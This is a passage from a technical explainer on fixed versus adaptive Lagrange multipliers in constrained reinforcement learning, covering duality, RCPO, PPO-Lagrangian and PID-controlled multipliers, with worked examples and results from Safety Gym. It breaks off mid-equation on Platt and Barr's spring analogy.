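# Adaptive Lagrange multipliers in constrained policy optimisation

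## Constrained reinforcement learning and the weight on cost

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards behaviour that earns more of it. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost, which measures collisions, wear, energy use or some other harm, and a limit that the cost must not exceed. Most methods multiply the cost by a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier and usually written λ, and subtract the result from the reward. A designer can choose λ before training and keep it constant (a fixed multiplier), or the training algorithm can raise and lower it according to how much cost the agent incurs (an adaptive multiplier).

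### A robot among hazards

Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI, is a standard test bed. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) describe its tasks in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. A robot moves around an open floor, earning small rewards for heading towards a goal and a large one for reaching it. Each time it reaches the goal, it gets a new one at a random place, until the episode ends at 1,000 steps. Hazards lie on the floor in new positions each episode, often across the direct path. Touching one adds to the cost but does not necessarily slow the robot down, so training on reward alone does little to teach the robot to avoid them.

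The robot's sensor readings make up the state. Its policy, π, is the rule for choosing actions, here a neural network that takes in the state and gives a probability to each action. The return J_R(π) is the expected sum of rewards over an episode under that policy, and J_C(π) is the expected sum of costs. Theoretical work usually discounts, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ below 1, but Stooke and colleagues used plain episode totals for the cost. J_C(π) must not exceed the cost limit, d, which they set to 25 for the simplest robot, a point that can turn and drive forwards or backwards.

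The states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, the reward and cost functions and the limit together make up a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The problem is then to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

The limit applies to the average cost per episode, so a policy with a cost of 0 in half its episodes and 50 in the other half exactly meets a limit of 25. The constraint does not favour a policy with an average cost of 10 over one that averages 25.

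Most of the experiments improve the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO is designed to make several rounds of updates on each batch of experience collected with the current policy. For each recorded action, it computes the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's, and it clips the objective so that pushing this ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε brings no further gain. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping the average was −0.39, largely because one task went very badly. In constrained training, limiting each change also means that the policy gets only part of the way towards the best response to the current λ before λ changes again.

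### From a limit to a penalty

The Lagrangian turns the limit into a penalty:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The constrained problem then becomes a min-max problem: find the λ ≥ 0 that minimises the maximum of L over all policies.

With λ fixed, the term λd is constant, so maximising L over policies is ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward minus λ times the cost, and any standard algorithm can be used. The maximum is at least the best return in the constrained problem, because L is at least the return for any policy that respects the limit. Each λ therefore gives an upper bound on the constrained optimum, and the outer minimisation searches for the lowest bound.

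OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for an open-source library of these algorithms, gives the objective as J_R − λJ_C, without the λd term. The omission makes no difference when optimising the policy, but minimising this expression over λ would keep increasing λ as long as the agent incurred any cost, even below the limit d. The update rule further down the page does subtract d.

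A solution of the min-max problem is a saddle point, a pair (π*, λ*) where no other policy raises L while λ stays at λ*, and no other λ lowers L while the policy stays at π*. At a saddle point, the product λ*(J_C(π*) − d) is zero, so either the cost equals the limit or the weight is zero. This condition is called complementary slackness. If the robot's best unconstrained route costs 12 and the limit is 25, the limit changes nothing and λ* = 0. If that route costs 80, the best permitted policy will normally cost exactly 25, and λ* will be positive.

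### The multiplier as a slope

Put cost on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical one, and mark for every cost c the highest return R(c) that any policy can reach at that cost. The resulting curve is the return-cost frontier, or Pareto frontier. Training with a weight λ leads, if it goes well, to the point that maximises R(c) − λc. On a smooth curve that bends downwards this is the point where the slope equals λ. Where the curve is steeper than λ, a little more cost buys more return than the penalty takes away; where it is shallower, the agent gains by backing off. For the chosen point to fall at the limit, λ has to match the slope there:

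λ* = R′(d).

So λ* is the extra return that one more unit of permitted cost would allow. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure how restrictive a limit is by the slope of the frontier. Tightening the limit reduces return a lot where the frontier is steep and only a little where it is flat, whatever the value of d.

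Suppose the frontier is R(c) = 10√c. Its slope is 5/√c, and setting that equal to λ gives the cost of the best response, c = 25/λ².

| Limit d | Weight λ | Resulting cost | Return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 25 | 50 | optimal, λ* = 1 |
| 6.25 | 2 | 6.25 | 25 | optimal, λ* = 2 |
| 6.25 | 1 | 25 | 50 | four times the allowed cost |
| 25 | 2 | 6.25 | 25 | within the limit, half the available return |

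A weight that was exactly right at one limit is badly wrong at the other, although the robot, the floor and the hazards are the same. A λ that is too high yields less return than the limit would have allowed, and this error is harder to notice because the policy still stays within the limit. Small errors also matter because the cost varies with the inverse square of λ. With a limit of 25, a weight of 0.9 instead of 1 gives a cost of about 31.

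The example also illustrates the min-max problem. For a given λ, the maximum of L is 25/λ + λd. At d = 25, this is 62.5 when λ is 0.5, 50 when λ is 1, and 62.5 when λ is 2. The lowest bound, 50, equals R(25), the best return that the limit permits. The derivative of the bound with respect to λ is d − 25/λ², which is the limit minus the current cost. Gradient descent therefore raises λ when the cost is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is under. Gradient-based multipliers follow this rule and tend to oscillate when the policy lags behind λ.

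A designer who knew the frontier could read λ* off it and would not need to adapt the multiplier. But the frontier depends on how the environment responds to actions, which the designer rarely knows in advance. The value of λ* also depends on the units. Stooke and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by ten multiplies λ* by ten but leaves the best policy unchanged. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues write in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that tuning the weights by hand "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself".

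An automatic rule will not necessarily beat a modest search over fixed weights. Schulman and colleagues compared the two for a different penalty, which discourages the policy from moving too far in a single update. Their adaptive rule halved or doubled the weight whenever the movement was too far from a target. The best adaptive setting scored 0.74 and the best of four fixed weights scored 0.72, while clipping scored 0.82 on the same scale. That penalty does not enforce a limit on harm, so the result does not carry over directly, but it is a reason to ask for the same comparison with the weight on cost.

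### What zero duality gap guarantees

In the square-root example, the lowest upper bound equalled the true optimum. In other optimisation problems the bound can be higher than the optimum, and the difference is called the duality gap. Convex problems have no gap under mild conditions. Reinforcement learning is not convex in the policy, so it needs a separate proof that there is no gap. Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) established this for CMDPs.

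Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero for general problems with continuous states and actions, the usual setting in robotics, provided that the reward and cost signals are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). The theorem also requires that the policy can be any stochastic policy, meaning any way of assigning probabilities to actions in each state.

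The proof relies mainly on randomisation. If a fair coin toss at the start of each episode decides whether to run a cautious policy or a fast one, the expected return and expected cost are both halfway between those of the two policies. Paternain and colleagues describe a policy by its occupation measure, the share of (discounted) time that it spends on each combination of state and action. Return and cost are linear in that measure, and the set of achievable measures is convex, so a single policy can achieve the same expected return and cost as the coin toss. The frontier therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points. This means it has a supporting line at every cost limit in its interior, and the slope of that line is λ*.

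Real training does not fully meet these conditions. A neural network cannot represent every stochastic policy. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where ε here measures how closely the network can imitate an arbitrary policy, so the loss is close to zero for a flexible enough network. But they acknowledge that commonly used networks mostly output the mean of a distribution, sometimes with a variance, and so generally lack that flexibility. Their convergence result also assumes that the learning algorithm gets within a fixed distance of the global maximum of L for every λ, which nobody can check for a deep network.

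They illustrate this with a small grid world in which an agent has to cross a river by a short unsafe bridge or a longer safe one, and the constraint requires it to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they computed the best response to each λ exactly, the duality gap effectively vanished. When they replaced the exact best response with a single policy-gradient step, the gap closed more slowly, but the agent still ended up on the safe bridge. With a very coarse representation of the grid, the agent could not learn a successful policy.

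The theorem is also specific to the standard CMDP. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a case where the transition probabilities are uncertain within a range and the constraint must hold for the worst of them. The duality gap in this case is positive, and it shrinks to zero only when the range narrows to a single point.

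The theorem equates the best constrained return with the lowest bound, but even when every assumption holds, it does not guarantee that training at λ* produces a policy that respects the limit. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with two actions. One has reward 0 and cost 0, the other has reward 1 and cost 1, and the limit on expected cost is 3/4. The best policy within the limit picks the second action three quarters of the time. The penalised agent always picks that action if λ is below 1 and never picks it if λ is above 1. At λ* = 1 both actions have a penalised reward of zero, so every policy maximises L, including those over the limit. The frontier in this example is a straight line of slope 1, so λ* matches the slope at every point and does not determine which one the agent reaches.

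Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in a patrol task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at a point between them. Choosing evenly between the permitted moves solves the task, but no pair of weights yields that policy alone. When they let the multipliers adapt over 400,000 rollouts, the policy kept switching between extremes. The time average over the whole run met the requirements, but stopping at any particular iteration did not guarantee a near-optimal policy.

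Averaging all the policies produced during training recovers the optimum. The average has to be over the policies themselves, not over the network's parameters, which would require storing every network produced during training. Engineers normally keep the last iterate, the policy that exists when training stops, and the zero-gap theorem offers no guarantee for that policy.

It is less clear how often this problem occurs. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect it to be widespread, because an unconstrained problem always has a deterministic best policy, while constrained problems often need a randomised one. Whenever a randomised policy is needed, several policies must tie at λ*. On a frontier that curves everywhere, like 10√c, policies with different costs cannot tie. Adding a strictly convex regularisation term, usually a bonus for randomness in the policy, also removes the ties, but it slightly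 changes the problem.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which introduced a rival method that recalculates the multiplier from scratch at every update, warned that with a learned multiplier, intermediate policies can violate the constraint and only the policy at convergence is guaranteed to satisfy it. In the patrol task the policy never converges, which suggests that learned multipliers do not always provide even that guarantee.

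### Three properties that go by the name of stability

Claims that one way of adjusting λ is more stable than another can mean different things. They can mean that λ approaches some value and stays near it. They can also mean that the cost stays steady during training, which matters most when a physical robot does the learning and each violation is a real collision. For this purpose, Stooke and colleagues strengthen the CMDP so that the limit applies to every policy during training, and they score a run by adding up the amount by which the cost exceeded the limit over all training iterations. Finally, stability can mean that the final policy reliably stays within the limit when training is repeated with different random seeds.

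Cost can stay steady during a run even when the multiplier λ does not. In an experiment with a four-legged robot and a cost limit of 200, Stooke and colleagues raised the learning rate of λ a hundredfold. The cost stopped oscillating, but the weight on cost began to swing between its extremes, and the returns fell.

Keeping the multiplier fixed during training does not ensure a reliable final policy. Spoor and colleagues trained a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, with a fixed weight they had chosen for a cost limit of 400. Over ten seeds, the average cost was 284, well below the limit, but the standard deviation was 428. Because costs cannot be negative, a standard deviation that large means some seeds must have finished well above 400.

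When a policy is trained entirely in simulation and deployed afterwards, the final policy must be reliable, but constraint violations during training are only a nuisance. When it is trained on real hardware, those violations matter too. In both cases, a steady multiplier is useful only if it helps make the final policy reliable or reduce violations during training.

### Algorithms that share the abbreviation CPPO

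Stooke and colleagues proposed an adaptive method called constraint-controlled PPO (CPPO). It sets λ with a PID controller, a feedback rule from engineering that combines the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Spoor and colleagues call the same algorithm CPPO-PID. PPO-Lagrangian, which appears in code as PPOLag or PPO-Lag, is the version of PPO that adjusts λ by the plain gradient rule.

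*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses the name CPPO for a different method, CVaR-PPO. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average outcome in the worst fraction of cases; at a confidence level of 0.9, it is the mean over the worst tenth of episodes. CVaR-PPO maximises the expected return while keeping the average return of those worst episodes above a threshold. The two methods are easy to confuse because CVaR-PPO also learns a Lagrange multiplier by gradient steps. But it has no separate cost signal, and it moves the threshold during training according to the agent's current returns. A good result for CVaR-PPO is therefore evidence that it avoids disastrous episodes, but little evidence that it can hold a measured cost under a fixed limit.

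The initials CPPO also fit *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023), a separate approach to constrained training. In *CPPO* (2025), they stand for Completion Pruning Policy Optimization, a way to speed up language model training by discarding some of the model's sampled answers. The full names constraint-controlled PPO (2020) and CVaR-PPO (2022) distinguish the two adaptive methods.

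## Gradient ascent on the multiplier: RCPO and PPO-Lagrangian

The simplest adaptive rule changes λ after each batch of experience in proportion to the excess cost:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

Here η is the learning rate of the multiplier, and J_C is the average cost of the latest episodes. With a limit of 25 and η = 0.01, an average cost of 80 per episode raises λ by 0.55, and an average cost of 15 lowers it by 0.1. The maximum with 0 keeps λ from going negative, because a negative λ would reward the agent for incurring cost. This update is the gradient descent on the upper bound from the square-root example. It is usually called gradient ascent because reversing the sign of the dual problem turns the minimisation over λ into a maximisation.

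As long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all excesses so far. It therefore rises while the cost is above the limit and falls only while the cost is below it. By the time the policy first complies, λ may already be too high. Stooke and colleagues traced the resulting swings to a lack of damping.

### The training loop

PPO-Lagrangian adds this rule to ordinary PPO. One round of training goes as follows:

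1. The agent runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, 20,000 steps in OmniSafe's example configuration.
2. The algorithm averages the episode costs and updates λ.
3. Two critics, networks that predict future reward and future cost from a given state, supply two estimates for every recorded action: how much more reward it brought than the policy's average behaviour in that state (the reward advantage, A_R), and how much more cost (A_C).
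4. PPO takes several rounds of clipped gradient steps that make actions with a high A_R − λA_C more likely.
5. Both critics train on the new data, and the loop starts again.

OmniSafe's explanation puts the λ update after the policy update, but its list of function calls puts it before. Updating λ after the policy delays its effect by one round, because the new value first applies to the next batch instead of the one that produced it.

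The designer no longer has to choose λ but must still choose its starting value and η. According to OmniSafe, the method is sensitive to both. If either is too large, the agent may earn little reward, and if they are too small, it may exceed the limit. The paper on CSPO, a later constrained method, tests both settings.

### Three learning speeds

Changing λ changes the objective that the policy is learning to maximise, so convergence is not obvious. The classic solution is to update λ and the policy at different speeds. Vivek Borkar used this approach in a 2005 actor-critic algorithm for CMDPs, and *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) adapted it to deep reinforcement learning as RCPO.

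RCPO subtracts the penalty from the reward at every step and trains a single critic on r − λc. The critic learns by comparing its prediction in one state with the reward plus its prediction in the next, which works for discounted sums but not for, say, average torque over an episode. It therefore uses a discounted sum of penalties as a guide, which can differ from the original constraint. RCPO updates λ using the original constraint, measured over whole episodes, because that is the quantity the designer wants to limit.

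The critic has the highest learning rate, the policy a lower one, and the multiplier the lowest. All three rates shrink over time, under these conditions:

- Each sequence of rates has an infinite sum, so that learning can cover any distance.
- The squared rates have a finite sum, so that the noise from random episodes averages out.
- The ratio of the multiplier's rate to the policy's goes to zero, as does the ratio of the policy's rate to the critic's.

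At update k, learning rates of k^−0.6 for the critic, k^−0.8 for the policy and 1/k for the multiplier would work. Each rate is about six times the next after 10,000 updates, and about sixteen times after a million.

The proof uses these gaps to analyse one process at a time. While the critic learns, the policy and λ barely move, so the critic converges to the true values for the current policy. On the policy's slower timescale, the critic is already accurate and λ is nearly constant, so the policy follows the gradient of L to a stationary point, θ(λ). On the slowest timescale, λ changes as if the policy were always at θ(λ), rising when that policy exceeds the constraint limit and falling when it is below the limit. Tessler and colleagues conclude that all three converge to a fixed point with probability 1.

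The fixed point may not be the best policy, and it may even exceed the cost limit. To prove that it satisfies the limit, "Reward Constrained Policy Optimization" assumes that every local minimum of the cost does so, which means that a large enough penalty always leads the agent to comply. For RCPO, the same must hold for every local minimum of the discounted penalty that it trains on. The paper gives the example of a robot with a limit on average torque, where applying no torque minimises both the cost and the discounted penalty and satisfies the limit. If the assumption fails, training can end at a policy that exceeds the limit, and the penalty then acts only as a regulariser that discourages cost.

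### Where deep learning departs from the proof

Nobody can check the assumption about local minima for a neural network with thousands of weights. The critic step relies on each update bringing the predictions closer to the true values, which holds when the critic can store a separate value for every state but can fail when a network has to generalise between states.

RCPO's own experiments do not follow the order of speeds. In the robot tasks, the policy's learning rate is 0.0003 and the critic's is 0.00015, so the critic is slower. The multiplier's rate starts at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and is multiplied by 1 − 10⁻⁹ at each update, a decay that Tessler and colleagues say is meant to avoid oscillation. Even if the rate were updated at each of the million training steps, it would fall by only 0.1%. It is effectively constant, and the theorem does not apply to constant rates.

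The theorem is also asymptotic. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* that such a result allows arbitrarily slow convergence, with oscillation and overshoot for any finite length of time. For deep learning, the argument supports only a rule of thumb that λ should change slowly enough for the policy to adapt. With slow changes, λ stays too low for a long stretch at the start of training, and the agent breaks the limit during that time.

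### RCPO against fixed weights

Tessler and colleagues first tested RCPO on a grid world where a rover must reach a goal without hitting rocks, and where shorter routes pass more rocks. They limited the probability of a crash to 1% in one version and 50% in another. In both, RCPO learned faster and with less variation than a Lagrangian method without the penalised critic. The experiment supports using the penalised critic but does not test whether λ should adapt, since both methods adapt it.

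Reward Constrained Policy Optimization reports experiments on six simulated robots, trained with PPO and required to keep average torque below 25% of the maximum. It tests RCPO against fixed penalty weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The table compares RCPO's final torque and reward with those of the best fixed weight that met the limit.

| Robot | RCPO: torque | RCPO: reward | Best compliant fixed λ | Its torque | Its reward |
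|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 24.0% | 72.7 | 100 | 2.4% | 11.7 |
| Walker2d | 25.2% | 591.6 | 0 | 24.6% | 3,364.1 |
| Hopper | 26.0% | 1,138.5 | 0.1 | 15.7% | 865.9 |
| Humanoid | 24.3% | 606.1 | none | – | – |
| HalfCheetah | 26.7% | 1,547.1 | 0.1 | 13.9% | −0.4 |
| Ant | 15.2% | 1,031.5 | 0.1 | 16.6% | 1,012.2 |

RCPO came close to the limit on all six robots, which no single fixed weight did, but it was strictly within the limit on only three. On Walker2d, PPO with no penalty met the limit and earned more than five times RCPO's reward, so the right multiplier there was zero. RCPO started λ at zero and still ended up with a much worse policy, perhaps because λ rose while the untrained robot was using too much torque.

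The grid of fixed weights is also very coarse. HalfCheetah used 40.8% torque at a weight of 0.00001 and 13.9% at 0.1. A weight that brings it to 25% probably lies in that ten-thousandfold gap, but Tessler and colleagues tested no weights there. Their results show that one weight does not suit all robots, but they do not show whether RCPO would beat a fixed weight tuned for each robot with a few more runs.

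They also argue more generally against fixed weights. Returns grow as the agent learns, so a penalty that is right at the end of training can outweigh the reward at the beginning, and the agent may learn to do nothing. An adaptive λ that starts at zero avoids this at first, but can cause the same problem if it rises before the agent has learned the task.

### PPO-Lagrangian on Safety Gym in 2019

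OpenAI announced the *Safety Gym* benchmark in November 2019. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei tested PPO-Lagrangian on its 18 constrained tasks, which combine three robots, three jobs and two densities of obstacles. They used a cost limit of 25 and three random seeds for every task. They also tested TRPO, PPO's predecessor, with a gradient-ascent multiplier, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which recalculates its multiplier at every update. They divided each score by that of unconstrained PPO. Excess cost counts only the amount over the limit.

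| Method | Return | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.018 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The gradient-ascent multiplier removed about 97% of the excess cost but also lost three quarters of the return. CPO kept most of the return but stayed well over the limit, which contradicted the CPO paper's earlier finding that it enforced constraints more reliably than Lagrangian methods. Ray and colleagues attribute the failure to approximation errors and suggest that the new tasks were harder than those in the earlier tests.

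The low return is difficult to interpret because nobody knows the return-cost frontier for these tasks. Meeting the limit unavoidably lowers the return, and poor training may lower it further. The results for the four-legged robot, Doggo, point to poor training. PPO without a constraint taught it to walk, but PPO-Lagrangian's normalised return was 0.0 after 100 million steps, compared with 0.35 for the point robot and 0.37 for the car. A robot that has not yet learned to walk earns little reward, which a penalty can easily outweigh.

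Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and caution that the scores do not represent the best each method could do. The only fixed weight they tested was zero. They argued that fixed weights are flawed in principle, because no one can work out the right weight from a safety requirement before training, and because a weight that is right for the final policy does not keep the agent safe while it learns. They acknowledge that a run whose cost swings widely can score the same as a steady one on their measure of safety during training, which is the average cost over the whole run.

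### Two policies and a multiplier that never settles

A small example shows how wide that gap can be. Suppose an agent has two deterministic policies. Policy A has return 10 and cost 40, policy B has return 2 and cost 0, and the cost limit is 20. The best solution is to choose between them by tossing a fair coin before each episode, which gives an expected return of 6 and an expected cost of 20.

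For a given λ, the penalised score is 10 − 40λ for A and 2 for B. A is better when λ is below 0.2 and B is better when it is above. Let the agent always find the better policy, and start at λ = 0 with η = 0.004:

| Update | λ | Better policy | Cost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 40 | +0.08 |
| 2 | 0.08 | A | 40 | +0.08 |
| 3 | 0.16 | A | 40 | +0.08 |
| 4 | 0.24 | B | 0 | −0.08 |
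| 5 | 0.16 | A | 40 | +0.08 |

From then on λ alternates between 0.16 and 0.24. Over the first 100 updates the agent uses A 51 times and B 49 times, for an average cost of 20.4 and an average return of 6.08. Over a longer run the averages approach 20 and 6, the values of the best mixture. But A has twice the allowed cost and B gives up most of the available return, and the designer ends up with whichever policy the agent is using when training stops.

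The averages come out right because of the way λ accumulates the excess. Each update raises λ by at least η(J_C − d), so after K updates

average excess cost ≤ (λ_K − λ_0)/(ηK).

If λ stays bounded, the right-hand side goes to zero as K grows. The inequality holds however badly the agent optimises its policy, and it restricts only the average. This is why theorists found guarantees much easier to prove for the average than for the last iterate.

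A smaller learning rate does not stop the policy from jumping between A and B. With η = 0.0003, λ takes 34 updates to pass 0.2 and then alternates between 0.198 and 0.204, and the jumps continue. If η shrinks towards zero, as two-timescale theory requires, λ converges to 0.2, but the policy still jumps. The convergence proof treats the policy as a function θ(λ), so convergence of λ guarantees convergence of the policy only if that function is continuous. Here θ(λ) is discontinuous at 0.2, the value to which λ converges.

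Fixing λ at 0.2 also fails, because A and B then tie, as in the earlier two-action example. Ding and colleagues use Csaba Szepesvári's term "scalarisation fallacy" for the belief that some fixed weight must solve the constrained problem.

A neural network changes its action probabilities gradually, so it would pass through mixtures of A and B when moving from A to B, but it would not stop at the right one. When the agent picks A half the time, the cost equals the limit and λ momentarily stops changing. However, this happens at the top and bottom of λ's oscillation, where λ is furthest from 0.2, so the policy continues to change.

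### Making the last policy converge

Ding and colleagues developed two methods with guarantees for the last iterate. Both update the policy and λ together, at the same learning rate, so neither depends on separate speeds. The first, regularised policy gradient primal-dual (RPG-PD), adds two terms to the Lagrangian:

L_τ(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) + τ(H(π) + λ²/2).

H is the policy's entropy, which measures how random its actions are, and τ sets the strength of both terms. The entropy term favours the more random of two otherwise equal policies, and the λ² term pulls λ towards zero. Together they give L_τ exactly one saddle point.

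The multiplier's update becomes

λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + η(J_C − d), clipped to the range from 0 to λ_max.

The factor 1 − ητ shrinks the old λ slightly at every update, so old excesses gradually lose their influence. To update the policy, the method multiplies each action's old probability by exp(ηQ) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here Q is the action's long-run value, including the penalty and the entropy bonus. The method also keeps every probability above a small minimum.

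In the two-policy example with τ = 1, the saddle point is at λ ≈ 0.1995, where the agent picks A with probability 0.505. The return is 6.04 and the cost is 20.2. This single policy is very close to the ideal mixture but slightly over the limit. The overshoot at a saddle point with positive λ is always τλ, so a smaller τ reduces it. Ding and colleagues recommend training with a slightly stricter limit and prove that, with a suitable margin, the last policy does not violate the real limit.

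Their theorem for RPG-PD covers problems with finitely many states and actions and assumes Slater's condition with margin ξ. The margin also determines λ_max, which is 1/((1 − γ)ξ) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With η proportional to ε⁴ and τ to ε², the last policy is within ε of the best return and at most ε over the limit after roughly 1/ε⁶ updates, times a logarithmic factor. Halving the permitted error takes at least 64 times as many updates. Ding and colleagues concede that this rate is slower than the known rates for averages.

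Their second method, optimistic policy gradient primal-dual (OPG-PD), adds no regularisation and so has no bias to correct. It keeps two copies of the policy and of λ. At each round it makes a provisional step using the previous gradient, measures the gradient at the point where that step lands, and uses this new gradient for the real step from the old position. Without clipping, the provisional multipliers follow

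λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η e_t + η(e_t − e_{t−1}),

where e_t is the excess cost at round t. The last term responds to the trend. If the cost is over the limit but already falling, λ rises by less than under the plain rule, which counters the overshoot.

For a small error ε, OPG-PD needs only about log²(1/ε) updates, far fewer than RPG-PD, but it requires stronger assumptions. Every state must have some chance of being the starting state, and all optimal policies must visit any given state equally often. The update count leaves out a constant that depends on the problem and could be large.

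In a numerical test with a step size of 0.1 for all methods, a natural-gradient version of the plain multiplier rule kept oscillating, and its last policy violated the constraint. RPG-PD oscillated at first and then settled, with a slightly lower reward because of the regularisation. OPG-PD hardly oscillated and earned the highest reward. The PID method of Stooke and colleagues was as steady as OPG-PD, but Ding and colleagues called it "highly sub-optimal". The test covered only one problem and one step size, so it is weak evidence of how a well-tuned PID controller would perform.

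The guarantees do not cover the networks that PPO trains. The basic theorems assume exact values for every action. Ding and colleagues extend RPG-PD to policies built on a linear function of hand-chosen features, but the errors in the estimated values must then shrink in proportion to ε⁸. Halving ε therefore requires errors 256 times smaller, and no deep critic is guaranteed to be that accurate.

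Later work has tried to extend the guarantees. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) names two aims for the field: convergence rates that do not depend on the number of states and actions, and support for several constraints at once. It lists the results of Ding and colleagues as covering a single constraint, although they say their theory extends readily to more. Work on the subject was continuing in October 2026 with *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026), which covers both primal-dual methods and dual descent, where the policy trains for many steps between changes of λ.

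### Tying the policy's learning rate to λ

Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, changed the policy's learning rate rather than the objective. The policy's gradient is the gradient of the return minus λ times the gradient of the cost, so a high λ can make the step much larger at the same learning rate. In their tests with a simulated car, a learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 when λ was fixed at 1, but worse when λ was fixed at 5. If λ moves between such values during training, no constant learning rate suits the whole run.

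Their analysis starts from how quickly the gradient of L can change as the policy's parameters change. If the bound on this is L_R for the return and L_C for the cost, it is L(λ) = L_R + λL_C for the penalised objective. They derived two upper bounds on the error left after one policy step and found the learning rate that minimises each:

- inverse-linear: 1/(2L(λ))
- inverse-quadratic: μ/(2L(λ)²), where μ measures how strongly the objective curves.

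These constants take a lot of computation to estimate for a neural network, so the practical version replaces them with settings the designer picks. The inverse-linear rate becomes H₁/(λ + H₂). With the paper's values of H₁ = 0.001 and H₂ = 3, the learning rate is 0.00025 at λ = 1 and half that at λ = 5.

Chen and colleagues prove that the average return over training comes close to the optimum and that the average cost meets the limit in the long run. The endless switching between A and B would satisfy both statements. The proof also assumes that the penalised objective, written as a quantity to minimise, is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Such an objective has a single best policy for each λ, so the tie at 0.2 could not arise. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning problems generally lack this property and suggest that it may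 hold near a local optimum.

Their experiments set λ with a PID controller instead of the plain gradient rule, because multipliers tend to overshoot and oscillate. They used the controller both for their method and for the constant learning rates they compared it with, so the comparison is a fair test of the learning rate. It does not show that adapting the rate would stabilise a gradient-ascent multiplier.

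The experiments trained agents on four simulated tasks, with a cost limit of 10 and five seeds each. With PPO, both adaptive rates beat all four constant rates on the two tasks where the agent moves in a circle and roughly matched the best constant rate on the two running tasks. All four tasks used the same H values.

They also scaled the settings for the running car by eight factors from 0.2 to 4, which took the constant learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.001:

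| Learning rate | Mean return | Spread of return across settings | Mean cost | Settings with average cost under 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 514 | 41 | 9.0 | 5 of 8 |
| Inverse-linear | 529 | 16 | 11.0 | 4 of 8 |
| Inverse-quadratic | 531 | 15 | 9.9 | 5 of 8 |

The adaptive rates made the return less sensitive to tuning, though much of the difference comes from the lowest constant rate, which learned too slowly and reached a return of only 421. The adaptive rates did not make the agent comply with the cost limit more often. Even at the original inverse-linear setting, where the cost averaged 9.98, the standard deviation across the five seeds was about 6, so some of the final policies must have exceeded the limit.

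## Constraint-controlled PPO: the multiplier as a feedback controller

A car's cruise control measures the speed, compares it with the speed the driver has set, and adjusts the throttle according to the difference. This is feedback control, and it works without an exact model of the engine or the road. Stooke and colleagues treat constrained training in the same way. They measure the average episode cost, compare it with the cost limit d, and adjust λ as cruise control adjusts the throttle. The system under control is the learning algorithm, which turns the current network and λ into the next network.

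In PID control, the proportional term is a multiple of the current error, the integral term is a multiple of the sum of all errors so far, and the derivative term is a multiple of the latest change in the error. A PI controller leaves out the derivative term.

### Gradient ascent as integral control

Gradient ascent on λ has only the integral term, because λ is η times the sum of past excesses. A cruise control with only this term would keep opening the throttle while the car was too slow, so the throttle would be widest open when the car reached the set speed, and the car would overshoot. Similarly, λ peaks as the cost falls to the limit, a quarter of a cycle after the cost peaks. Stooke and colleagues found this 90-degree lag when they trained Doggo, a four-legged robot, on a button-pressing task with a cost limit of 200. They call it characteristic of badly tuned integral controllers.

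"Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods" also questions whether λ should follow the gradient rule. Each update only partly optimises the policy, and the pressure towards higher cost changes as the agent learns to earn more reward. Even a run that starts at the optimal multiplier λ* can drift away from it, and some other sequence of values of λ may keep the cost closer to the limit during training.

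### Friction in the learning dynamics

In 1988, Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, showed that such swings follow the equation of a mass on a spring. They wrote the problem as minimising f subject to g = 0. Here f is minus the return, g is the cost minus the limit, and θ stands for the policy's parameters. If training runs in very small steps, and a prime marks the rate of change over training time, then

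θ′ = −∇f − λ∇g

λ′ = αg,

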